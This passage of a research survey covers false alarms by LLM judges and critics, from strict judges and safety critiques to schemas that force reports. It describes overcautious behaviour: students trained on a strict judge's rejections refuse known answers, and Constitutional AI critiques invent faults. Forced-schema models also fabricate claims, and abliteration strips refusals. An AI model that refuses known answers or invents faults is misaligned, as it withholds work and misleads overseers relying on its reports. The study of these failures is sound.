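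One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was set to accept only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96% likely. Among the 750 training questions, the student, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the student replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other questions about former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before, although it still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the student still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

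Yue and Vance tested whether the 12 verdicts were the cause by copying the verdicts the judge gave at a more lenient setting and changing only those 12. The student refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected.

This damage does not show up in the usual summary figures. Students trained with strict judges and students trained with random rejections both refused about 26 known answers per 100 new questions, but the refusals of those trained with judges were concentrated in particular subjects. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges rejected the same answers. Anyone training a model on a judge's verdicts therefore needs to measure false alarms separately for each kind of question.

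### A judge of assistants with memory

A judge with far fewer false alarms can still distort a study's results. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested office assistants that store past emails and retrieve them when writing new replies. The risk is that one person's details end up in a reply to someone else. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5 (not a small model), looked for leaks of private information, unauthorised commitments and other unsafe content.

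A human annotator checked the judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair written with memory and one without. On the replies written with memory, the judge made 175 true reports, 112 false alarms and 2 misses, which gives a recall of 99%, a false-alarm rate of 17% and a precision of 61%. About 21% of these replies contained real violations, almost the same share as in the flight-booking sample, so this judge's precision can be compared directly with the flight-booking judge's 24%.

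Most of the false alarms concerned confidentiality, where 61 of the judge's 156 reports were right (39% precision). Al-Tawaha and colleagues sorted all 159 disagreements between the judge and the annotator by cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The judge treated normal office work as a violation | 78 |
| The judge cited information that was not in the reply | 31 |
| The judge mistook a person's own data for someone else's | 26 |
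| Both found a violation but disagreed about its type | 16 |
| The judge missed a violation in the reply written without memory | 6 |
| Other | 2 |

The first cause is over-strict reading, and the second is fabricated evidence. In one hallucinated leak, the assistant had retrieved lab results for a patient called Thomas Davis, but its reply discussed only another patient, Samantha. The judge reported that the reply referred to information about Thomas Davis, although his name did not appear in it. The retrieved memory was in the judge's prompt, and the judge may have confused it with the reply. Searching the reply for his name would have exposed the mistake.

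The false-alarm rate also varied with the source of the emails, from 29% for a synthetic university registrar's office and 17% for a synthetic medical practice to 1% for real emails from the energy company Enron. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the difference to professional routines that the judge mistook for violations. The prompt may have contributed. It has a section for potential violations, and the synthetic emails come with notes on how an assistant might fail. Such notes could lead a judge to expect a leak, though the study did not test this.

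The false alarms roughly doubled the study's main measure, the rate of violations caused by memory. The judge's verdicts led to 161 such labels, of which the annotator confirmed 81. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound. They argue that the errors cannot explain why violations increased as memory grew, because the causes of error do not depend on how much is stored. This is open to doubt because the judge's false-alarm rate was 5% on replies written without memory and 17% on those written with it, and the study does not report how the rate changed as more emails accumulated.

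A second experiment, which needed no judge, provides better evidence for the trend. Al-Tawaha and colleagues placed unique strings among the passwords and keys available to software agents, then searched the agents' replies, files and logs for those strings. In all seven combinations of model and platform, leaks became more common as memory grew.

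## Prompts that assume a fault: ErrorBench and the critique step of Constitutional AI

The judge in the flight-booking audit raised its false alarms under a neutral prompt. Many critics are instead given a presupposing prompt, which says that there is a fault and asks the critic to find it. For example, *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) gives models a Python function with the words "It contains a bug. Find the bug and explain how to fix it." The researchers chose this wording so that a model could not simply answer every time that there was no error. That is reasonable when every function in the test has a bug. In everyday use, though, nobody knows beforehand whether there is one, and a model that follows the instruction has to report a bug even when the code is sound.

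### The same passages under five prompts

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Kun, 2026) measured how much such statements change what a model reports. Its test, ErrorBench, uses 143 four-sentence passages from CoNLL-2014, a collection of essays by learners of English in which annotators marked the grammatical errors. Each passage has three to seven marked errors, with an average of 4.9. Six commercial models listed the errors in each passage and gave a total. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small-tier.

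The five prompts differed only in their wording about the number of errors. One asked whether the text had any grammatical errors and requested a list if it did. Another stated that the text contained errors. The other three gave an exact number: the annotator's count, two fewer, or two more. The table shows how far each model's average total was above or below the annotator's count.

| Model | Asked whether there are errors | Told there are errors | Told two too few | Told the right number | Told two too many |
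|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.7 | +2.4 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.8 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −1.6 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 | +2.6 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 |

When the number of errors stated in the prompt rose by 4, from its lowest value to its highest, the GPT and Claude models' totals rose by 3.3 to 3.7. When the stated number was two too high, GPT-5.4 reported exactly the stated number of errors in every passage. The Gemini models' totals rose by less than 0.2. However, they listed only about half as many errors as the annotator had marked, whatever the prompt, so their steadier totals don't make them better proofreaders.

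The plain statement that the text contained errors had a much smaller effect. It added about half an error per passage for Haiku and GPT-5.4 and slightly more for GPT-4o, and it did not increase the other models' totals. Kun describes the increase as statistically reliable only for the two GPT models. But by the paper's own effect sizes, Haiku's increase was the most consistent from passage to passage, and GPT-4o's was mostly noise.

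When the prompt gave no number of errors, GPT-5.4 listed an average of 12.2 per passage, 7.3 more than the annotator, while the smaller and cheaper Haiku averaged only 0.2 more than the annotator. Telling GPT-5.4 to expect two more errors than the annotator had marked lowered its average to 6.9. Haiku's counts were still far off on some passages, including one in which it listed 11 errors where the annotator had marked 3.

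### What the extra reports were worth

Telling a critic how many errors to find can make it look much better than it is. Some evaluations compare only the number of errors a model reports with the number marked in the passage, so a model that lists five imaginary errors in a passage with five real ones gets a perfect score. Under this scoring, GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 0.58 when the prompt gave no number to 0.99 when it gave the correct one.

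Kun therefore also checked whether the reports pointed at the right words. The measure was F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision (P) more weight than recall (R):

F0.5 = 1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R)

GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 both with and without the right number. Its scores and average totals imply that, with the number, its precision rose from about 18% to 20% while its recall fell from about 44% to 20%. It cut its list by more than half, but dropped matching and non-matching reports at nearly the same rate.

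When the number of errors stated in the prompt rose from two below the actual number to two above it, the GPT and Claude models each reported between three and four more errors per passage. By the same calculation, about 2% of GPT-5.4's additional reports matched a marked error, compared with 15% of GPT-4o's, 22% of Haiku's and 27% of Sonnet's. These estimates are probably too low. The models described each error in at most ten words, and the scoring program could not locate 22% of the descriptions in the text, so it counted them as wrong.

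In a second test on 100 of the passages, Kun had the models write out the corrected text as well. A standard program, ERRANT, then extracted their changes and compared them with two annotators' corrections. The GPT and Claude models' F0.5 scores rose or fell by no more than about 0.06 from the low to the high number. The Gemini models often left out the corrected text, so their scores in this test mean little.

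### A passage with four errors and a prompt that promised six

Kun prints one case in full. A learner wrote that other people think our lives are full of happiness "with no problem at all", and that such people come to "think of theirselves lowly and may lead to depression". The annotator marked four errors: "problem" should be plural, "theirselves" should be "themselves", "lowly" should be "badly", and "this" is missing before "may lead".

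When asked whether the text had errors, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When told that there were exactly six, it kept that correction and added five reports. Four were about a space before a comma or full stop, and the fifth was about the article "a" before "depression", where the text has no article. It still missed the other three errors that the annotator had marked.

The four complaints about spacing may have been true, though Kun calls them fabrication. The CoNLL-2014 files put a space between each punctuation mark and the word before it, and GPT-4o quoted the fragments with those spaces in place. If Kun did not remove the spaces before sending the passages to the models, these four complaints are nitpicks about the file format, and only the complaint about the article is an invented fault.

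### Invented errors or overlooked ones

The same doubt applies to the surplus as a whole, because an annotator can overlook errors too. In the passage where Haiku listed 11 errors, the annotator marked three but missed the incorrect comma in "connecting people, from around the world". Most of Haiku's reports on that passage concerned punctuation. When told to expect one error, Haiku reported only the most obvious, "the their friends".

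Kun's second test roughly shows how much the choice of annotator matters. Accepting corrections from either annotator, instead of only the first, raised the F0.5 scores by 0.12 to 0.16 on average. When the prompt stated no number, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.30 to 0.48 and Haiku from 0.29 to 0.47, so the model with the long lists did about as well as the one with the short lists. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) found something similar by accident. The researchers used Llama 3 70B to remove superfluous spaces from the corrected sentences in grammar datasets, and in less than 10% of cases it also changed something else. On a first inspection, most of those changes fixed errors that the human annotators had left in.

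Some of GPT-5.4's 7.3 extra reports per passage therefore likely identify real errors or suggest defensible improvements, so they should not all be counted as false alarms. But this can't explain the effect of the stated number, because a passage contains the same errors under all five prompts, including any the annotators missed.

Another limitation of ErrorBench, more important for false alarms, is that every passage had at least three marked errors. A prompt saying that the text contained errors was therefore always correct, so the study can't show how often such a prompt makes a model find fault with sound work.

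### Tests that include sound code and clean text

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a known security flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. In one prompt, they asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and in a second, to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". The code and the answer format stayed the same. The table shows how much higher each rate was with the second prompt.

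| Model | Rise in false-alarm rate (points) | Rise in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.4 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19.7 | 22.0 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 15.3 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 5.6 |

Asking for violations raised the false-alarm rate of all eight models, by 18 points on average. It also raised recall by about 20 points but hardly changed precision. Like the longer prompts in Jin and Chen's code reviews, the wording mainly affected how readily the models reported a fault. Shahriar and colleagues also found that models often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without being able to name the actual flaw.

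Shahriar and colleagues point out that the two prompts set slightly different tasks, since one asks the model to check that rules are followed and the other asks it to look for violations. But they also ran a neutral prompt, which asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Compared with the neutral prompt, asking for violations still increased false alarms by more than it increased recall in at least seven of the eight models.

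Warning a model about false alarms may reduce them, but a second pair of prompts shows that it can also lower recall. One prompt began with a sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code, including fewer delays from false alarms. The other began with a sentence about the damage that a missed vulnerability can do. The models' false-alarm rates were 19 to 37 points lower with the first sentence than with the second, but their recall was also 14 to 36 points lower. Most of the difference in recall came from the first sentence, which lowered recall by about 25 points compared with the neutral prompt. The warning about missed vulnerabilities left recall almost unchanged, perhaps because a model asked to look for security flaws already treats a miss as serious.

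Not every model reacts this way to every wording. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that telling models a bug was present had irregular effects when the code had already been repaired. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised slightly fewer false alarms when told this, though the drop could be due to chance.

A study of Chinese proofreading provides evidence on how a small model handles clean text, although it did not vary the prompt. For *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took professional texts on current affairs, finance, law and medicine, planted errors in most of them and left some clean. They told the model to make as few changes as possible and allowed it to return an empty list. The table gives the number of changes per 100 characters.

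| Model | Text with language and factual errors | Clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Changes actually needed | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| The same model trained for error correction | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Qwen3-4B, the small model, made as many changes to clean text as to text full of errors. At that rate, it would make about one needless correction to a clean paragraph of average length (466 characters). The larger models changed clean text more often than Qwen3-4B did, but they made more changes to text with errors than to clean text. Extra training in error correction made the small model change both kinds of text more often.

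These surplus changes are less likely than those in ErrorBench to fix real errors, because Kai and colleagues had annotators review the models' suggestions while building the dataset and correct any real errors they found. Many of the remaining changes concerned style, with reasons such as "more formal" or "more standard", and are nitpicks at best. Kai and colleagues conclude that models told to correct errors look for something to change in order to complete the task. If so, asking for corrections can imply that there is a fault, even when the instructions allow the model to answer that there is none.

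### The critique step of Constitutional AI

An influential set of critique prompts is older than all these experiments. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presents Anthropic's method for training a model to be harmless without human labels of what is harmful. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply. The same model then receives a critique request, such as "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful", followed by a list of further faults, from racism to illegality. It is then asked to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The cycle runs four times, and the rewritten responses become training data for a new model.

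For each cycle, a program picks one of 16 pairs of requests at random. Three of the 16 critique requests are worded as if the response is harmful. Four others call for the strongest argument against the response or for ways to improve it. Six are more open questions, such as whether the assistant gave any advice that might encourage illegal activity.

The assumption of harm was usually correct in the first cycle, because the requests were designed to provoke harmful replies and the model had not been trained to refuse them. But Bai and colleagues observed that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. From the second cycle on, the model was mostly criticising text with little wrong in it, though the critique requests still came from the same list.

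An example in the Constitutional AI paper shows this. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model gives practical tips. The first critique rightly objects, although it adds the strained point that stealing sweets and gum can harm lower-income communities. The revised answer advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls it "perfect", so the model could report no fault when there was none. The third says the answer should also have stated that theft is illegal and strongly discouraged, but the answer had already done both, so the omission was made up. The fourth says that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing suggests that the user is a child. The final revision drops the statement that theft is illegal, which the third critique had said should be included.

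Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and wrote that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". They did not count how often this happened. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses.

The most likely explanation is that the revisions did not depend much on the critiques. The revision request tells the model to remove all harmful content, which it can do whatever the critique says. Bai and colleagues tested this by leaving the critique out. For the large models, direct revisions scored almost as well for harmlessness as revisions that followed a critique, but the smaller models benefited from writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the step for all sizes, partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

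The harmlessness score in Constitutional AI also hid the drawbacks of false alarms. An overstated criticism pushes the next revision towards more caution, which the score rewards. A separate helpfulness score fell as the revisions went on. The experiment therefore shows that inaccurate critiques can accompany safer answers when the first draft is usually harmful. It does not show that a critique prompt that assumes a fault is safe to use on ordinary answers, most of which need no such repair.

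### The critique step in small models

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried the method on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, using abliteration, which suppresses a single direction in a model's internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, criticised its own answers and rewrote them once.

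Chacón Menke and Tan's critique prompt allows for the possibility that the answer has no fault. It tells the model to "identify if the answer is harmful, unethical, dangerous, or illegal" and to recommend a refusal "if necessary". They request changes only if the response is problematic. They arrived at this wording by trial and error, and report that naming the kinds of harm and adding "if necessary" stopped the model from flagging harmless answers and altering them needlessly.

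This is the most direct advice available on wording a critique prompt for small models, but the paper offers little evidence for it and gives no false-alarm rate for any version of the prompt. Naming the harms cannot be enough, since Bai and colleagues' requests also name them. Changing "ways in which" to "if" may matter more, but Chacón Menke and Tan do not discuss that change separately.

They do report how well the method removed harm, and the four models differed widely.

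| Model | Harm removed by self-critique | Usual reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Most; no harmful answers left in several categories | Either missed the harm or kept it and added a warning |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Much, but less consistently | Saw the harm but kept it and added a warning |
| Gemma-2-9B | Little | Missed the harm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Little | Missed the harm |

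The best of the four is a Llama model trained to reason before it answers, and Chacón Menke and Tan think this reasoning helped. Some critiques suggested improvements to a harmful answer, which could have made it more dangerous.

A conditional prompt could cause misses like those of Gemma and Qwen, since wording that makes a model report fewer faults usually lowers recall. The experiment can't show whether it did, because it didn't test a prompt that presupposes a fault. Abliteration is another possible cause, especially for Qwen. On a test of everyday moral judgment, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7% after abliteration, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the two Llama models lost less than one point. When asked whether a described action was wrong, the altered Qwen model almost always answered "no", but it could still classify harmful situations correctly in multiple-choice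 questions.

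## Answer formats with no place for "no fault found"

A prompt can ask neutrally whether an output has a fault while the answer format leaves no way to say that it has none. Because programs usually read a judge's answers, developers often have the judge fill in an output schema, a fixed form with named fields and lists, typically in a notation called JSON. If the schema requires at least one entry in a list of violations, the judge must report a violation even when the output is sound. None of the studies below tested such a schema on a judge reading sound outputs, but its effect follows from how the software enforces a schema, and experiments on related tasks show how often small models decline when the format lets them.

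### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks the next token accordingly. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. The software works out from the schema and the text so far which tokens may come next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula that amounts to this:

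new probability = old probability / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for a blocked one

Z is the total probability the model had given to the allowed tokens. OpenAI promises in its *Structured Outputs* documentation that the model will not omit a required field or use a value outside a fixed list.

The following example is calculated from this rule, not measured in an experiment. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 sound outputs and opens a list of violations for each. At that point, it assigns a 95% probability to the closing bracket, which would leave the list empty, and 5% to the start of a first entry. If the schema allows an empty list, Z is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the judge reports violations in about 50 outputs. If the schema requires at least one entry, the software blocks the closing bracket. Z is then 0.05, the probability of starting an entry becomes 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, and the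 judge reports violations in all 1,000 outputs.

The result would be the same if the judge had given the empty list a probability of 99.9%, because the rescaling discards how unlikely the remaining tokens were. The judge would flag every faulty output too, so its precision would equal the share of outputs that are faulty. The figure of 50 assumes that the software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. With randomness set to zero, it always takes the most likely token, so the permissive schema would produce no reports and the strict one would still produce 1,000.

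### Forms that demand evidence

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what models write in fields they cannot fill truthfully. Thirteen models read social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in prose, in a JSON form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in a form with compulsory fields, including a list with a minimum length. Any specific claim about the replies was invented. The table shows how often six of the models made such claims.

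| Model | Prose (%) | Form with a "none" value (%) | Compulsory fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused the form) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

The effect of the form is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction until the fields became compulsory. The small-tier Claude Haiku 4.5 explained in prose why it could not fill in the compulsory form, which is honest but would break a program that expects JSON. All eight small models in the study invented reactions every time under compulsory fields, but they had already done so in 65 to 100% of their prose answers, so there was little room for the rate to rise.

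Usman then used constrained decoding to make five small models fill in the form, which still allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. In about 200 trials, no model used either option for the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction, although two models sometimes did for the level of controversy. Usman concludes that the models avoid these options wherever using them would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that the models failed to detect that the evidence was missing, since they invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers.

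Telling the models not to infer sentiment made no difference to four of the six that Usman tested with required fields. Phi-4, however, went from inventing a reaction every time to leaving every field empty, though with only ten trials. It could do this only because the prompt requested the format without enforcing it, whereas constrained decoding would have blocked the empty fields.

Usman's second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 always picked a customer sentiment from the fixed list, but it wrote in the free-text quotation field that no quote was available. A judge forced to add an entry might likewise write "no violation" in a free-text field, and a program that only counts entries would still record a fault.

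### When a model should call no tool

Small models rarely declined in *PhantomFill* even when answering in prose, so its results cannot show how much enforcement discourages them from declining. Tool calling is the nearest case where researchers have measured this. The model sees a list of tools, such as a weather service, and must name the one that suits the user's request or answer "None". A needless tool call corresponds to a judge's false alarm.

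*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on 200 requests in English and Korean. Each request appeared once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once without one. In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the constrained condition, it could write only one line, which the software limited to one of the ten tool names or "None". The free scores below are partly calculated from the differences that Lee reports.

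| Model and language | Correctly declined, free (%) | Correctly declined, constrained (%) | Right tool, free (%) | Right tool, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
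| Qwen3-4B, Korean | 58.2 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 68.7 |

The constraint clearly reduced correct refusals in four of the six rows and clearly increased them in none, while correct tool choices rose in all six. Lee interprets this as a shift in the threshold for naming a tool, much like the shift Shahriar and colleagues produced by asking for violations. Under the constraint, the only possible error on a request that needed no tool was to call one. The models did so on 36.5 to 64.5% of these requests, although "None" was always available.

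Rescaling can explain why a model doesn't choose an answer that the constraint allows. In an invented example, a model gives 70% to beginning an explanation that would end in "None", 20% to the name of a tool, and 10% to "None" itself. Without the constraint, it will probably write the explanation and answer "None". With the explanation blocked, the other two options are rescaled to 67% for the tool and 33% for "None". One of Lee's exploratory analyses fits this account, since the share of probability that the constraint blocked predicted the damage to an item only when that share exceeded about 48%.

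Some of the constraint's gains come from making answers readable. Lee also ran a condition that cut the answer off after one line but did not restrict the words. Compared with that condition, the constraint turned 698 wrong responses into correct refusals, and 545 of those responses had contained no readable answer. For the smallest model in Korean, the cut-off lowered the score by 20 points and the constraint raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the free and constrained conditions would have shown almost no effect.

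Lee did not test a list without "None", because a model could then never decline and the rate of needless calls would be 100% by construction. How much harm leaving out "None" would do depends on how often the model otherwise declines correctly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B correctly declined to call a tool in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in 46.0%.

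The same arithmetic applies to judges. A judge that must pick a broken rule from a fixed list or answer "none" faces a very similar choice to a model choosing a tool, so a small model may not use "none" even when it is offered. The size of Lee's effect is less transferable. Lee tested three sizes of one model family, which answered in one line with no room to reason. The prompts for requests without a suitable tool also contained two examples answered "None", which probably raised the refusal rate. Deciding whether a text breaks a rule is also a different skill from matching a request to a tool.

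### The dispute over structured output

Researchers disagree about whether output formats generally make models less accurate. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute the loss mainly to asking for a format. Across six open models, asking for one such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. They warn against applying this result to tool calling, where a constraint can affect which answers are possible as well as how they are formatted.

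Verma found the reverse on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by only a few points and sometimes improved it. Enforcing a JSON grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 80.5% to 55.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, prove that constrained decoding does no harm under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the constraint, and the correct answer must satisfy the constraint. The software then never blocks a token of the correct answer. At each step it divides that token's probability by Z, which is at most 1, so the probability of the whole answer can only rise or stay the same:

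P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, free) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

In experiments with models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding did as well as or better than free decoding when the prompts and formats matched. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to join the last letters of several names, constrained decoding raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4% with the same reasoning.

The losses that others measured can occur when these conditions are not met. If a grammar also constrains the reasoning, the model may reason differently and reach another answer, which could have happened to Llama in Verma's test. The proof also treats an answer in the wrong format as wrong, whereas Lee's tool-calling study accepted a "None" that came after some explanation, so the constraint can lower the score in that study without contradicting the proof.

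*The Format Tax* and Verma got opposite results with the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same format, JSON. The request for JSON alone lowered accuracy by 9.1 points on competition mathematics in *The Format Tax*, but raised it by 4.2 points on school mathematics in Verma. The difficulty of the problems, the prompts or the scoring could explain the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues note that their proof can fail when the constraint excludes the correct answer. For a judge, this exception matters most, because the correct answer for a sound output is an empty list. If the schema allows an empty list, the proof applies, and enforcing the schema cannot make that answer less likely as long as the prompt and the reasoning stay the same. A schema that requires at least one entry reduces the probability of the correct answer to zero.

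Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, argues that schemas are needed to measure judges' verdicts reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers and was supposed to end its free text with "A", "B" or "tie". About 24% of its replies had no readable verdict, and enforcing a schema removed nearly all of these failures. This failure rate was unusually high because Ayyagari gave the model a minimal reasoning budget, which seems to have caused repetitive text that hit the length limit. The recommendation is compatible with the proof because Ayyagari's schema put the explanation before the verdict and allowed "tie".

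### Valid forms with wrong content

Passing a schema check is weak evidence that an answer is right, especially for small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short synthetic problems. Enforcing a schema raised the share of answers that fit it from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Answers that fit the schema but were wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total. One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate.

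Ray's calendar test is clearer because the forms were always valid. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations. In one case, a request for 30 minutes became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

Enforcing a format can also improve the content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that it raised Llama-3.2-1B's content accuracy from 0.77 to as much as 0.99 on 14 tasks. On a receipt task, it raised the content accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini from 0 to 1 by making them write prices as numbers instead of text. But requiring at least one entry in a list guarantees only that an entry exists, whatever it contains. When a task called for a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B met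 the requirement by requesting only the search. Llama-3.2-1B included the email, but its text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Large models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% were right in every field. A judge's report can therefore be valid JSON even if the rule, quotation and reason in it are all false, and a system that checks only whether reports are readable will not detect the errors.

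### A self-critic with five kinds of error

Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, studied a critic whose format had no option for "no error". Qwen3-8B answered questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Whenever an automatic check rejected its answer, the model had to diagnose the mistake and try again, with a limit of five attempts. It reflected in free text in one version, while in the other, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error types, such as a faulty inference or a formatting mismatch, and write a rule for correcting it.

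Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with free reflection and 38% with the fixed form. In 96 cases the first diagnosis was a formatting mismatch, and on 58 questions the model repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing" and suggests that satisfying the form used up capacity the model needed to find the real error.

The experiment does not establish that cause. The drop in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.059), and more than half of the questions were chosen because free reflection had previously solved them, which favours free reflection. The formatting diagnosis was also sometimes correct. When asked over how many centuries some dwellings were built, the model answered "Three", which the check rejected because the key was "three centuries". With the fixed form, the model added the missing word. With free reflection, it correctly judged that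 its answer was right but repeated it unchanged. Zhou attributes the large number of formatting diagnoses mainly to this strict matching. In such cases the most accurate diagnosis would have been that the answer was right and the check was wrong, but the form did not include that option.

### Choosing a schema for a judge

A judge's schema should make "no fault found" a valid answer, either as an explicit value or as an empty list. The arithmetic and *PhantomFill* support this, but none of these studies tested it directly by comparing schemas on the same judge. The explicit value has been tested on other tasks. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always used it, but the small models rarely did, so developers should check how often their own judge uses it on outputs known to be sound. They could also log Z at the point where the list opens. A low value, such as the 0.05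 in the example above, would suggest that the schema was overriding the judge, though none of these studies tested Z as a warning signal.

Some judge prompts already use optional lists. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to list only the rules that an output broke and to leave out any that do not apply. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) combines a verdict with a list of findings that may be empty, and each finding needs a reason from a fixed set. Neither paper compares an optional list with a compulsory one. An optional list does not always stop a judge from reporting faults that do not exist. The small model that Kai and colleagues tested on Chinese proofreading could return an empty list, yet it changed clean text as often as faulty text.

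If a field accepted only the names of existing rules, a judge couldn't invent a rule, but it could still attach fabricated evidence to a real one. Requiring a quoted passage for each finding makes the evidence easier to check, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a required citation modestly reduced false reports. The form should require a quotation only when the judge reports a fault, because requiring one in every answer would make the judge supply evidence of a fault even when there is none.

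A model writes fields in sequence, so if the verdict comes first, the judge commits to it before writing any analysis. Ayyagari's schema avoids this, as does OpenAI's example of a mathematics tutor, which lists the steps before the final answer. A more thorough separation lets the model answer freely and uses a second call to convert the answer into JSON. In *The Format Tax*, this improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Hidden reasoning before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. These tests covered mathematics, science and logic, so the benefit for judging is still an inference. The schema for the second call must also accept an empty list, or the conversion will turn a judge's finding of no fault into a reported fault.

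## Critics trained to find bugs: CriticGPT and the tests of critique that followed

Prompts and schemas mostly change how readily a critic reports a fault, but training can also change how well it tells real faults from imaginary ones. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential attempt at this kind of training. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT was not a small model, and newer models have long since overtaken it, but the study measured a tradeoff that still matters for critics of any size. A critic that finds more real bugs also tends to report more bugs that don't exist.

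### Training on inserted bugs

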